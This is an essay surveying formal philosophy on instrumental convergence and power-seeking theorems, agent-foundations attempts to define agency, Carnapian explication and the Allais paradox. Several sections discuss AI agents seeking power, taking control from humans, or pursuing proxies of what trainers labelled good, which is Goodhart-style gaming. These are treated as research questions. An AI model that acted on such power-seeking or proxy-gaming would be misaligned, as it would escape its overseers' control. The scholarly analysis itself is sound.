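One of Thorstad's objections uses an imagined place called Dreamland. The robot's left door now leads to a hundred connected states instead of one shutdown state. The robot can move freely between them but never leave, and in each it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The left branch now contains a copy of the right one, so most reward functions favour going left. If we can infer from the theorem what agents will probably do, designers can make them harmless by building a Dreamland.

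Nobody expects this to work, because a robot with a goal in the outside world would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. If a hundred states can matter no more to the agent than one, the number of states is not a good guide to its choice. A defender of the theorem can answer that the kitchen, the garden and the garage differ in ways that agents are likely to care about, and the states in Dreamland don't. This seems right, but it assumes something about what agents care about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed not to need such an assumption.

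Thorstad also questions whether the rearrangements are evidence about any actual agent. He imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder, and says that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Just as in the robot's case, 18 of the 24 arrangements of these numbers favour one of the three crimes. But his values came from his upbringing rather than a random arrangement of the numbers, so nobody would conclude that he came close to being a criminal, and adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't make him more dangerous.

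Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that some arrangements may be likelier than others, but they thought it might still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad is more optimistic. When he told GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. This shows that the model can recognise a moral objection, but it is weaker evidence of what a more capable agent would do if the objection conflicted with a goal it had been pursuing for months.

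### Random desires

To model complete ignorance of an agent's desires, Gallow supposes in *Instrumental Divergence* that chance determines how much the agent wants each possible outcome, independently and with no outcome favoured in advance. If the agent makes only one choice, between two acts, each act is equally likely to be the better one. This holds even if one act brings more money, because the agent is as likely to prefer the outcomes in which it is poor as those in which it is rich.

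Three biases do appear when the choices are more complicated. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a certain outcome and each of two others leads to a coin toss between two further outcomes. The value of a coin toss is the average of its two outcomes' values, so it tends to be closer to the middle. The certain outcome is therefore more likely than either coin toss to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. If the agent's desires follow a bell curve, the certain outcome is best about 37% of the time, rather than a third of the time.

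The other two biases are towards keeping one's present desires and choosing acts that leave more choices for later. The second fits the robot's preference for the right door. But Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving oneself, and concludes that the results give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. Taking control from humans might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to deal with.

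The bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality only requires an agent to take the means to goals it has. An agent that drops a goal doesn't violate this requirement, because it no longer has that goal. One can reply that the agent still had the goal when it chose to drop it. The realistic agent of the previous section doesn't change its utility function for this reason.

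### Power that can't be ranked

Tarsney tries to preserve what is true in the original remark. His agents maximise expected utility in a decision tree, a diagram of the choices and chance events ahead of them. An agent has more power at one point in a tree than at another if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over final outcomes. As in Gallow's model, the agent's utilities are random, but Tarsney assumes much less about their distribution. He assumes that no outcome has an advantage over any other, that every pattern of utilities is possible, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

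If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it also lets the agent improve slightly on each of those lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will take some risk to reach it. Survival roughly meets this second condition, because an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died. Free information meets the first, by the reasoning in Good's theorem.

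Few real choices are so one-sided, since most actions close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power, one that can compare any two positions, can predict what random agents will tend to choose. This includes ranking positions by how likely the agent could make each possible event on average.

His proof relies on a pair of options, which we can illustrate with an employee whose firm will send her to one of four cities. She can veto one city, which leaves the other three equally likely, or she can name a favourite, which then has a 1/2 chance, while each of the others has a 1/6 chance.

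| | Veto one city | Name a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| She would be happy in any city but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| She would be happy in only one city | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The entries are her chances of being happy. She wants the veto if she is easy to please and the right to name a favourite if she is hard to please. We can't infer how easy she is to please from knowing nothing about which city she prefers, so we can't say which option gives her more power in a sense that would predict her choice.

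Absolute power is an important exception. An agent that had it could bring about any outcome for certain, so no other position can be better for the agent, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of getting such power, unless they could already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it. It is much less informative about agents in a world like the present one, where many others also hold power and seeking it is risky.

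One agent can also have power without others having less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are so obliging that they would agree to whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. They would start to compete for power only if they wanted different toppings and stopped giving way.

Thorstad's 2026 paper concentrates on Turner's theorem and doesn't take up Tarsney's results, but the two philosophers disagree less than their titles suggest. Tarsney thinks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't claim that real agents will have anything like random goals, and he leaves open how hard it will be to give them good ones. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that the chance is anywhere near 50%. To settle this, they would need to know which goals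 training tends to produce, and none of the theorems models that.

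## Whether agency itself can be defined mathematically

People say that a cat wants to come in and that a car doesn't want to start, and they usually mean only the first literally. The models in the previous sections don't explain the difference, because they all start with an agent that already has preferences, beliefs or a reward function, and are used to work out what it will do. Researchers in a field called agent foundations try to define mathematically what an agent is. Many of them hope that this will help to make artificial agents safe, and a definition meant for that purpose has to meet unusual demands.

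### Definitions without loopholes

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth (2022) explains these demands with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, it made tiny, useless ones, and when they rewarded it for total weight, it made nails like lumps of steel. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide to what we care about once people try to maximize it.

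Wentworth expects the same trouble if people train a powerful artificial system by labelling outcomes as good or bad. The system may pursue whatever looks good to them, or something else that happened to match their labels during training. Either way, its behaviour could seem fine until it searches hard among unfamiliar options.

Wentworth looks for what he calls "true names", mathematical formulations that keep working however hard someone searches for loopholes. Carnap let an exact concept differ from the old one in cases that didn't matter for its purpose, but Wentworth needs a concept that is right even in the cases a clever opponent would choose.

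His example is a piece of secure equipment that leaks a radio signal. The engineers make sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but an eavesdropper still learns something about those signals by using more complicated statistics. Suppose the internal signal X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the leaked signal Y is 0 when X is 0 and 1 otherwise. Correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relation between two quantities. Here the average of X is 0 whether Y is 0 or 1, so the correlation is zero. Yet an eavesdropper who picks up Y can tell whether X is 0.

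Mutual information measures everything that one signal reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = the sum, over all pairs (*x*, *y*), of P(*x*, *y*) × log₂[P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) × P(*y*))]

The pair (0, 0) contributes 1/3 × log₂ 3, or 0.528, and the pairs (−1, 1) and (1, 1) each contribute 1/3 × log₂ 1.5, or 0.195. The total is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify X. The total is zero only if P(*x*, *y*) equals P(*x*) × P(*y*) for every pair, so that hearing the leaked radio signal doesn't change the odds of any internal signal. No analysis of the radio signal alone can then help the eavesdropper.

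People sometimes solve such problems without an exact theory. Competition and reputation led nail makers to produce decent nails long before economists had robust mathematical models of either. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key only once, seemed secure before anyone could prove that it was. Wentworth answers that people also repeatedly got markets and encryption badly wrong, because it is hard to tell which parts of a working arrangement are essential.

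### Can anyone certify a zero?

Critics objected that nobody could confirm that a real device leaks zero information. Suppose we toss two independent fair coins three times each and both land heads, heads, tails. The mutual information in this small sample is 0.92 bits, although the true value is zero. A larger sample gives a better estimate, but no finite sample can prove that the true value is zero, and in a physical device it almost certainly isn't.

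Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about measures that fail in new situations, not measures that are slightly off everywhere. Suppose a measure is never wrong by more than 1, and the best available option is truly worth 100. The measure gives that option at least 99, so whichever option it ranks first must score at least 99 and truly be worth at least 98. No amount of maximising the measure can lose more than 2. The weight of a nail doesn't meet this condition, because it stops being even roughly right once nails become heavy enough.

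This helps only if the engineers can show that the error is small everywhere. Wentworth compared their task to writing software. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop, but programmers can still write programs that plainly do. His critic answered that programmers can read their own code, whereas engineers know a physical device only through a limited number of observations. In practice, engineers know a good deal about how their devices work and can add lead shielding until the leak is within some tolerance. But a sufficiently resourceful opponent might exploit even a tiny leak, and such opponents were the reason for wanting a true name.

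More modestly, the definition still lets engineers prove that the device is secure if certain assumptions about it hold, so they know which assumptions to check. Defenders of the approach add that the aim is to build a machine that isn't looking for flaws, rather than to contain a hostile one that will exploit any flaw.

The right concept also doesn't help if people apply it to the wrong things. Suppose a device holds a secret bit and draws high or low power at random, and its radio emits a 1 whenever the secret and the power level differ. These four cases are equally likely:

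| Secret | Power | Radio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The radio signal and the power level each have zero mutual information with the secret, but an eavesdropper who has both can work out the secret every time. The engineers should have required zero mutual information between the secret and everything the eavesdropper can observe, taken together.

### What "Alice wants an apple" takes for granted

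Wentworth could use an existing, exact concept from information theory, but "wanting" is harder to define. He illustrated this with an imaginary conversation in which a philosopher begins a question about ethics by supposing that Alice and Bob both want an apple, and a researcher keeps interrupting to ask how to write that as a computer program.

The philosopher suggests giving Alice a utility function, which the researcher takes to mean that, other things being equal, she accepts trades that get her the apple and refuses trades that lose it. In the standard theory, the philosopher explains, this function depends on variables in Alice's own picture of the world, to which she attaches probabilities. So she needs a world model, an internal description she can use to predict what will happen. But nothing yet connects the variable called "apple" in her model to any actual apple, so she might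 be just as satisfied by a convincing picture of one.

How much of the researcher's list we need depends on what the definition is for, as Carnap would have expected. For a puzzle about how to divide an apple, we could represent the apple as an object with a single property, its owner, and give Alice a utility of 1 if she owns it and 0 otherwise. This is enough because all that matters in the puzzle is that she and Bob want the same thing. It isn't enough for someone building a robot to fetch apples, who has to specify what counts as an apple.

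Needing several definitions at once is useful because we can test them against one another. Wentworth compares the search for these definitions to physics in 1665, when people knew force only as the feeling of a push or a pull. We trust the modern concept partly because force equals mass times acceleration in an enormous range of experiments. If wanting, believing and acting had equally exact definitions, we could look for relations between them that hold just as widely.

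### Three ways to judge a thermostat

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than its setting and off when the room is warm enough. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called it the simplest artefact that we can usefully describe as wanting something. Describing it this way means taking what he called the intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent that acts on beliefs and desires. We take the physical stance when we instead predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of.

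Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between these stances into a calculation. To describe a system as a device is to say which output follows each input. To describe it as an agent is to name a goal and suppose that it usually does whatever best achieves that goal. An observer considers many descriptions of both kinds, gives the two kinds equal weight at first, and uses Bayes' rule:

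P(agent, given the behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the average probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, and D is the same average for the device descriptions. The averages can be weighted to favour short descriptions, with each extra bit halving a description's weight.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, since the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The neural network that proposed moves for the go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at go" is much shorter than a list of the network's numerical settings. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally long. If the second description were three bits shorter, it would have eight times the weight of the first, and the probability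 that the thermostat is an agent would be 8/9.

Orseau and colleagues also built a small grid world in which a triangle moves among four coloured balloons. We can use their formulas to judge a triangle that is already moving along a narrow corridor and takes five more steps in the same direction, with the red balloon somewhere ahead and the other three behind.

- **As an agent.** The observer doesn't know how often the triangle makes mistakes, and learns this as it moves. If its goal is the red balloon, the chances of its five moves are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, which multiply to 1/6. There are four equally likely goals, so this contributes 1/24.
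- **As a device.** The observer has to learn what the triangle does when the cell ahead is empty. With four possible moves, the chances are 1/4, 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and 5/8, which multiply to 1/56.

The other three goals add very little, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 70%. If all four balloons were behind it, the same calculation would give about 4%.

These numbers depend on what the observer considers possible. Someone who thought there were 20 equally likely goals, 19 of them behind the triangle, would put the first probability at only 33%. More evidence reduces the disagreement, and after 20 steps the two observers would give about 95% and 81%. But they would give the same probabilities for a ball rolling down the corridor, because their list of devices has no special entry for things that keep going straight. They have to learn that rule from scratch, while heading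 for the red balloon is on their list from the start.

Another difficulty arises if a device description can be any computer program, because one such program is a general planner with a goal attached. We can then rewrite any agent as a device by including the planner, which adds only a fixed length to the description. This limits how strongly evidence can ever favour the agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for their running time, which counts heavily against the planner. But agent descriptions still incur no penalty for planning, so now everything may look like an agent. The proposed remedy is to penalise longer goals more heavily. The line between agents and devices thus depends partly on which penalties the observer applies, and the paper's subtitle accordingly calls the definition "relative".

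*Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2022), defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose an electrician swaps wires so that the signal for heating turns on the air conditioning. A person who wanted a warm room would notice and stop sending the signal. An ordinary thermostat would keep sending it as the room got colder, so by this test it isn't an agent, even though it does what such a person would do with the original wiring.

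But the answer depends on what we count as the system. An engineer who had known about the swapped wires would have built the thermostat to send the opposite signal. If we include the engineer's design work, the system does adapt to the effects of its actions. A controller that learns by trial and error would adapt without an engineer, but only if it had time to learn.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) aim to explain in what sense a system behaves *as if* it were an agent, without trying to separate real agents from the rest. Their theory is meant to cover even thermostats, whose agency philosophers and scientists have long disputed. It describes an imagined environment with a signal that marks success. This environment represents both the system's supposed beliefs about its surroundings and its supposed goal. We may attribute these beliefs and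 this goal to the system if its behaviour would give it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

We can attribute beliefs and a goal to every system, though some attributions are trivial. If we suppose that a stone believes it will succeed whatever it does, then whatever it does is optimal. More informative attributions also fit some systems that don't seem like agents. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems we can pick out exactly by some goal and set of beliefs are those that behave deterministically, meaning that they never act at random. These include clocks as well as simple thermostats.

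The theory has an unexpected implication for how attributed beliefs should change. Suppose one of two switches turns off a distant alarm, and someone thinks there is a 60% chance that it is the left one. She has time to press twice but can't tell whether the alarm has stopped. She presses the left switch and learns nothing, so by Bayes' rule she should still think there is a 60% chance that it is the correct one. Yet she should press the other switch next, because her second press matters only if the first one failed. To explain her second press as the best means to her goal, we can attribute to her the beliefs she would have if she knew that the first had failed. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system whose behaviour is optimal always allows an attribution that develops in this way, as though the system kept learning that it hadn't yet succeeded. This can fail for systems with limited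 memory.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

The philosopher in Wentworth's conversation gave Alice a world model because standard expected utility theory uses one. In *General agents need world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove a theorem that instead derives a world model from an agent's competence.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, which the agent can observe completely. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. Each goal given to the agent is either a sequence of sub-goals that it must achieve in order or a choice between two such sequences. The agent counts as competent up to depth *n* if, for every goal with at most *n* sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance. If δ is 0.1,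 its chance of success is at least 90% of the best possible agent's.

To see how we can extract a model from such an agent, suppose we want to know the probability *p* that pulling a certain lever opens a door. We tell the agent that it can succeed in either of two ways:

1. Start by stepping left, then pull the lever ten times and have the door open at most *r* times.
2. Start by stepping right, then pull the lever ten times and have the door open more than *r* times.

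The agent's first step shows which outcome it is betting on. Suppose *p* is 0.3. The chance that the door opens at most twice is 38%, so a perfect agent steps right when *r* is 2. The chance that it opens at most three times is 65%, so the agent steps left when *r* is 3. Because the agent switches at 3 out of 10, we estimate *p* at 0.3 without pulling the lever ourselves. Repeating this for every action and every state it might lead to gives us a model of the environment.

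An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only when the two outcomes are not too far from equally likely. The theorem limits the error in each estimate to

√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

Each pull of the lever uses two sub-goals and the first step uses one more, so ten pulls require a depth of 21. With *p* = 0.3 and a perfect agent, the error is then at most about 0.14. With a thousand pulls and δ = 0.1, it is at most about 0.015. The choices of an agent that is competent at longer tasks must therefore fit a more accurate model.

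The formula gives no limit when *n* is 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that agents competent only at immediate goals needn't have such a model. To press whichever button is most likely to open a door, an agent only has to know which button that is, not how likely it is to work. The theorem also doesn't apply to a thermostat, which pursues one goal and can't take instructions to pursue others.

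Savage inferred a person's credences from her choice of what to stake a prize on, and the lever works in much the same way. But his axioms require only that her choices be consistent with one another, so her credences could be wildly wrong. Here the agent has to succeed, so the probabilities we infer have to be close to the true ones. This relies on a very demanding assumption, since few real agents are competent at every goal of a given length, including odd ones such as having a door open at most three times out of ten. The theorem shows that the agent's choices, across enough goals, contain the same information as a model, but not that the agent stores that model anywhere in a form we would recognise.

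### An argument about armchairs

These results came mostly from mathematics, and people in the field disagree about whether that is enough. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes the work as neither quite mathematics nor quite science, because researchers are trying to understand something in the real world but do so by reading, thinking and proving theorems. Altair can't think of an experiment that would help with his own research, and he thinks asking for one misunderstands the kind of work it is.

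Altair's main reason is that he thinks decades of living among agents have already given researchers enough information about agency, but they don't yet understand it. Chemists, by contrast, needed many observations because everyday experience fits many theories of matter. Altair also wrote that the powerful artificial agents he worries about didn't yet exist, and would be too dangerous to create for an experiment.

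Altair compares agency to computation, which doesn't depend on what a computer is made of. He doubts that Archimedes could have discovered the theory of computation, because nothing in his life would have suggested a computing machine. But he thinks people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, could have worked it out without knowing about transistors.

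An anonymous critic of Altair's essay replied that computation may be a rare success. Nobody has formalised plenty of other intuitive ideas well, and Altair hasn't shown whether agency is more like them or like computation. For every simple model that captures something important about the world, many similar-looking ones don't, and proving more theorems about a model doesn't show which kind it is. Altair's defenders cite Einstein's thought experiments and Turing's machines as products of pure thought, and the critic answers that experiments later refined or confirmed such ideas. Either side can choose its examples, and the successes are much better known than the failures.

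The critic also pointed out that people and existing artificial systems are agents we can study now. People behave like agents in some ways and not in others, and a theory of agency should specify which. Altair almost certainly doesn't have all the facts about this yet. If people and current systems are too untidy for the theory to apply to them, the first very powerful systems may be too.

Altair replied that by "experiments" he hadn't meant all contact with reality. He said he constantly worried about whether his assumptions were realistic, and intended to apply his theory once he had one that made strong claims. After more than three years he didn't have such a theory, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took several more. This clarification makes his position more reasonable but harder to assess, because for now there is nothing to test.

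Altair's comparison with computation is weaker than it looks. He described Turing as trying to understand computation in order to build better computers, but others in the same discussion pointed out that Turing was trying to solve Hilbert's decision problem. Turing therefore knew what his definition had to accomplish and could tell when it had done so. Agent foundations has no single problem of this kind. Turing's definition also turned out to be equivalent to Church's, whereas the definitions of agency proposed so far differ even on whether a thermostat is an agent.

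Nate Showell likened the field to string theory, which critics say makes no testable predictions. Altair answered that he wants a theory of agency in general, which should make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Cole Wyeth gave an example of a prediction that he thought the theory had already made. He had expected language models to be fairly good at predicting sequences drawn from a theoretical "universal distribution" without extra training, and they apparently were. However, he called the link between this result and the theory very loose.

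Mateusz Bagiński suggested that agency might be more like the subjects of complex systems research, where people can prove some neat results but have to find out much else by simulation or observation. Surprising observations can also give theorists something to explain. For example, biologists measured how animals' energy use grows with their size before anyone derived the pattern from the way bodies distribute resources.

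Nobody in this debate has a good way to tell in advance which comparison is right. The critic quoted AI researcher Richard Ngo's response to a story about two groups of early astronomers. In the story, one group insisted that planets move in simple curves, the other insisted that nature is too messy for simple rules, and the first group was closer to the truth. Ngo had objected that if the groups were studying what makes people happy, the first might spend a long time writing elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications. But he joined the discussion to say that he had largely changed his mind, and that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

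### Is there a middle position?

According to an argument published in June 2026, it is meaningless to take the compromise position that agent foundations is worthwhile but needs more contact with experiments. On this view, if agency is like computation, the finished theory will be a self-contained network of definitions and proofs. It won't need experiments, just as the theory of what is computable isn't improved by building computers. If agency isn't like computation, it is a confused subject, and researchers should give it up and direct their experiments at whatever real subjects remain.

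A subject can be confused in several ways. It may refer to nothing, make sense only as part of a wider theory, or treat several subjects as one. For example, someone around 1800 might have tried to explain the blue of the sky, the blue of a gemstone and blue as a symbol of death in poetry, but understanding all three would not have given them a general theory of blueness.

One reply was that agent foundations is meant to help make real systems safe. Its proofs could be valid without any experiments, but they can't serve that purpose unless they describe those systems. The argument's author agreed that a theory describing real systems would be the most satisfying outcome, but thought that a theory of simpler agents might still help people avoid the dangers of more complex ones. Under the original argument, experiments can also show which parts of a theory are worth pursuing, but this work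 falls outside the field.

That concession removes most of the practical disagreement, since people who ask for more experiments mainly want to know whether researchers are studying the right definitions. People may need experiments to find a theory even if the finished theory needs none. For example, no proof about Turing machines could have shown that they resemble a clerk with a pencil, so Turing had to rely on what he knew about clerks. Wentworth's own test for a true name requires both mathematical proof and empirical evidence that whatever fits the definition also has the other properties people expect.

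A companion essay, *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026), addresses the more useful question of how different the universe could be before a given definition stopped working. The essay was still under revision, and it offers a comparison with computation more than a conclusion. What a Turing machine can compute, given unlimited time, would be the same under any laws of physics. What anyone can compute in a reasonable time depends on some very general facts about our universe, and what a particular computer can do depends on its chips. These questions about computation belong to different disciplines, and experiments matter more in some than in others.

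Agency may divide up in the same way. Richens and colleagues' theorem holds in any world that meets its assumptions, whatever the laws of physics. On Orseau and colleagues' definition, whether an observer should call a thermostat an agent depends on which descriptions the observer finds simple and how much computing power they have. No theorem can show how far human beings are agents without evidence about what they do.

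## When the formal version and the intuition disagree

A theorem sometimes contradicts something that people feel sure of. Since the proof is not in doubt, they have to give up either their judgement or one of the definitions and axioms that the proof starts from. Van Fraassen's principle implied that a woman about to take the drug LSQ should already believe she can fly, and philosophers changed the principle rather than accept this. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that knowing one's own weakness can lead to a worse choice of film, and in that case it made more sense to give up the opinion that self-knowledge always helps.

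### Changing the subject

In 1963 Peter Strawson argued that an exact substitute for an everyday idea may not address the question people were asking. He imagined a man who says he wishes he understood the human heart and is given a physiology textbook. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) reconstructs his argument from one of Carnap's examples, in which physicists replace the everyday notion of warmth with temperature.

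Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is wrong. So it seems that the plate isn't really warm or cold at all, which is hard to believe. The puzzle disappears if we talk only about temperature, because a thermometer gives a single reading and at least one of them has misjudged the temperature. But this doesn't show which step of the original argument was wrong or why it seemed right, and for Strawson, solving a philosophical puzzle means explaining both. Perhaps people use "warm" both for a property of the plate and for how it feels, and "temperature" avoids the puzzle only by dropping one of these uses.

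Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome instead, and nobody accuses her of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. In *Explication Defended*, Maher (2007) accepts Carnap's conclusion but rejects this argument, because the bacteriologist never had a problem about pocketknives, whereas someone puzzled by warmth has a problem about the everyday concept itself.

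Maher replies that an exact concept can help answer the everyday question without replacing it. To find out whether an ordinary sentence is true, we write an exact counterpart and try to prove or disprove it. Writing the counterpart may reveal that the ordinary sentence was ambiguous or incomplete. If the exact concepts have matched the everyday ones in other cases, they will probably match here too, so the result is some evidence about the ordinary sentence. We can also translate the proof back into ordinary words and see whether it still convinces us.

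Maher applies this to a claim by the philosopher Jean Nicod, that observing a thing that is both F and G makes it more probable that all F are G. For example, seeing a black crow should make it more probable that all crows are black. Trying to write this in terms of probability reveals that the claim leaves out what else the observer knows. I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free evidence, showed in the 1960s that this background knowledge can reverse the effect. Suppose someone thinks she is equally likely to live in either of two worlds. One has 100 crows, all black, and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. She picks a bird at random, and it is a black crow. This was about ten times as likely in the world with the white crow, so her credence that all crows are black should fall from 1/2 to about 1/11.

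Maher therefore asked whether Nicod's claim holds for someone with no background evidence. He defined an exact substitute for "confirms", argued that it matches the everyday idea in other cases, and proved that the claim is false for the substitute. He then showed that the proof still makes sense in ordinary words.

Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, description and enlightenment*, respond with a dilemma. If the exact concept differs a lot from the everyday one, the proof probably relies on an exactness that the everyday concept lacks, so it won't apply to that concept. If the two hardly differ, we could have argued about the everyday concept directly. They also think that some everyday questions have no answer. If a machine turned one person into two perfect copies, our concept of a person wouldn't determine whether both were her, because we have never had to apply it to such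 cases. If we used a stricter concept to get an answer, we would be answering a different question.

The second half of Schroeder and Preston's dilemma is too hasty. We can say in ordinary words that the man looking for his keys may gain a little confidence or lose a lot, but it took an equation to see that the two possibilities balance exactly. They would let a writer work with the equation and then leave it out of the published text, but a reader who wants to work out the next case herself needs it too.

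Pinder concludes that a narrower form of Strawson's objection still applies to people who replace the everyday concept behind a puzzle with one that doesn't produce it. For example, a vivid dream can feel just like waking life, so it seems that nobody knows he isn't dreaming, and therefore that nobody knows he is sitting in his armchair. A philosopher might replace "knowledge" with "belief produced by a reliable process". A man who is awake in his armchair may well have such a belief, even if a dream could feel the same. This removes the puzzle but doesn't explain why the argument about dreams seemed convincing.

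If the philosopher keeps both concepts and argues that knowledge is like reliable belief in the relevant way, she hasn't changed the subject. But she has to explain how the two concepts are related, and Pinder agrees with Strawson that this explanation matters a great deal. The objection doesn't affect the astronomers who redefined "planet", because they wanted a good classification, not an explanation of why the old word was puzzling.

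A decision theorist can use "rational" as a technical term for maximising expected utility, but that definition doesn't settle whether it is foolish to want a sure thing.

### Similar, but not too similar

We would learn nothing from an exact concept that matched the everyday one perfectly, but one that differed greatly might be about something else. The philosophers Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck call this the paradox of adequate formalization. In terms of Carnap's four criteria, similarity conflicts with fruitfulness.

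The history of deductive argument shows that as a theory becomes more exact, it can leave out more of the practice it describes. Debaters in Plato's Academy used examples and analogies as well as strict deductions. Aristotle then defined a deduction as an argument whose conclusion follows necessarily from its premises, which excluded the examples and analogies. His formal system covered even less, since it dealt only with two-premise arguments made up of sentences such as "All A are B" and "Some A are not B".

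"Paradox" may be too strong a word for a disagreement between a formal concept and intuition. A formal concept can agree with ordinary usage where people are confident and depart from it where they are vague, which makes it both recognisable and informative. The difficult cases are the ones where it contradicts a confident judgement.

Sometimes an outside test can decide such a case. Dutilh Novaes and Reck discuss simple statistical formulas that ignore most of what an expert would consider. One of them, the Goldberg Rule, uses a personality questionnaire to classify psychiatric patients as neurotic or psychotic. It is right about 70% of the time, compared with 55% to 67% for experts. If the formula and an expert disagree and we know nothing else, we should bet on the formula. We could also compare the theorems about power with how trained agents behave.

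A theory of how people *ought* to choose is much harder to test against something outside the theory, because a good outcome doesn't show that the choice was wise. For example, a woman who gambles and wins a million may still have been foolish to gamble.

### Two choices about a million

The best-known conflict of this sort comes from the choices that Maurice Allais devised. In their usual form, a person first chooses between these two options:

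- **The certain million.** She gets 1 million for sure.
- **The gamble.** She has an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

She then makes a separate choice between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million, with nothing otherwise.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 5 million in the second. In the first choice, even a 1% risk of ending up with nothing seems too high when they could have a million for certain. In the second, they will probably get nothing either way, and 10% feels much the same as 11%, so they choose the larger prize.

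Nobody who maximises expected utility can make both choices. Let the utility of nothing be 0, that of 5 million be 1 and that of 1 million be *v*. Someone who prefers the certain million to the gamble must have

*v* > 0.89*v* + 0.10, and therefore 0.11*v* > 0.10

But someone who prefers the 10% chance of 5 million must have

0.10 > 0.11*v*

These contradict each other whatever *v* is, so the conflict doesn't depend on how cautious she is. A cautious person with *v* = 0.95 takes the certain 1 million and then the 11% chance of 1 million, while a bolder person with *v* = 0.8 takes the gamble and then the 10% chance of 5 million. Expected utility theory allows both patterns, but not caution in one choice and boldness in the other.

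### Savage's hundred tickets

Allais put choices like these to Leonard Savage at a conference in Paris in 1952, and Savage made the forbidden combination. On reflection he changed his mind. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he explained why by imagining that a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles every prize. Here the prizes are in millions:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
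|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 11% chance of 1 million | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% chance of 5 million | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option she picks. They pay a million in the choice between the certain million and the gamble, and nothing in the other, so they give her no reason to prefer either option. If we cover the last column, the two choices are identical, so someone who plays safe in one should play safe in the other.

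Savage illustrated what he called the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before an election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. He should therefore buy now, even though he doesn't know who will win. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom is the corresponding assumption for lotteries with known odds.

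Savage asked himself what he would want if he knew his ticket was one of the first eleven. He found he would rather have the smaller prize outright than a 10 in 11 chance of the larger one, so he reversed his choice between the two long shots. "I have corrected an error," he wrote. He compared himself to a man buying a car who is tempted to add a radio for about $94 because this seems trifling beside the car's price. If the man already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio.

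The table doesn't determine which choice Savage should have changed. He could equally have kept the 10% chance of 5 million and given up the certain million. The principle showed him that two of his intuitions conflicted, but he still needed a third, about a simpler case, to decide between them.

### The value of being safe

Allais denied that a sensible person has to judge her options ticket by ticket. She may also care about an option as a whole, including whether it makes her safe. With the certain million, she can't end up with nothing. We miss this when we look at one column at a time, because it is a fact about all 100 tickets together. If she takes the gamble, she gives up that safety, because ticket 1 would leave her with nothing. She gives up no such safety in choosing between the long shots, since either one could leave her with nothing.

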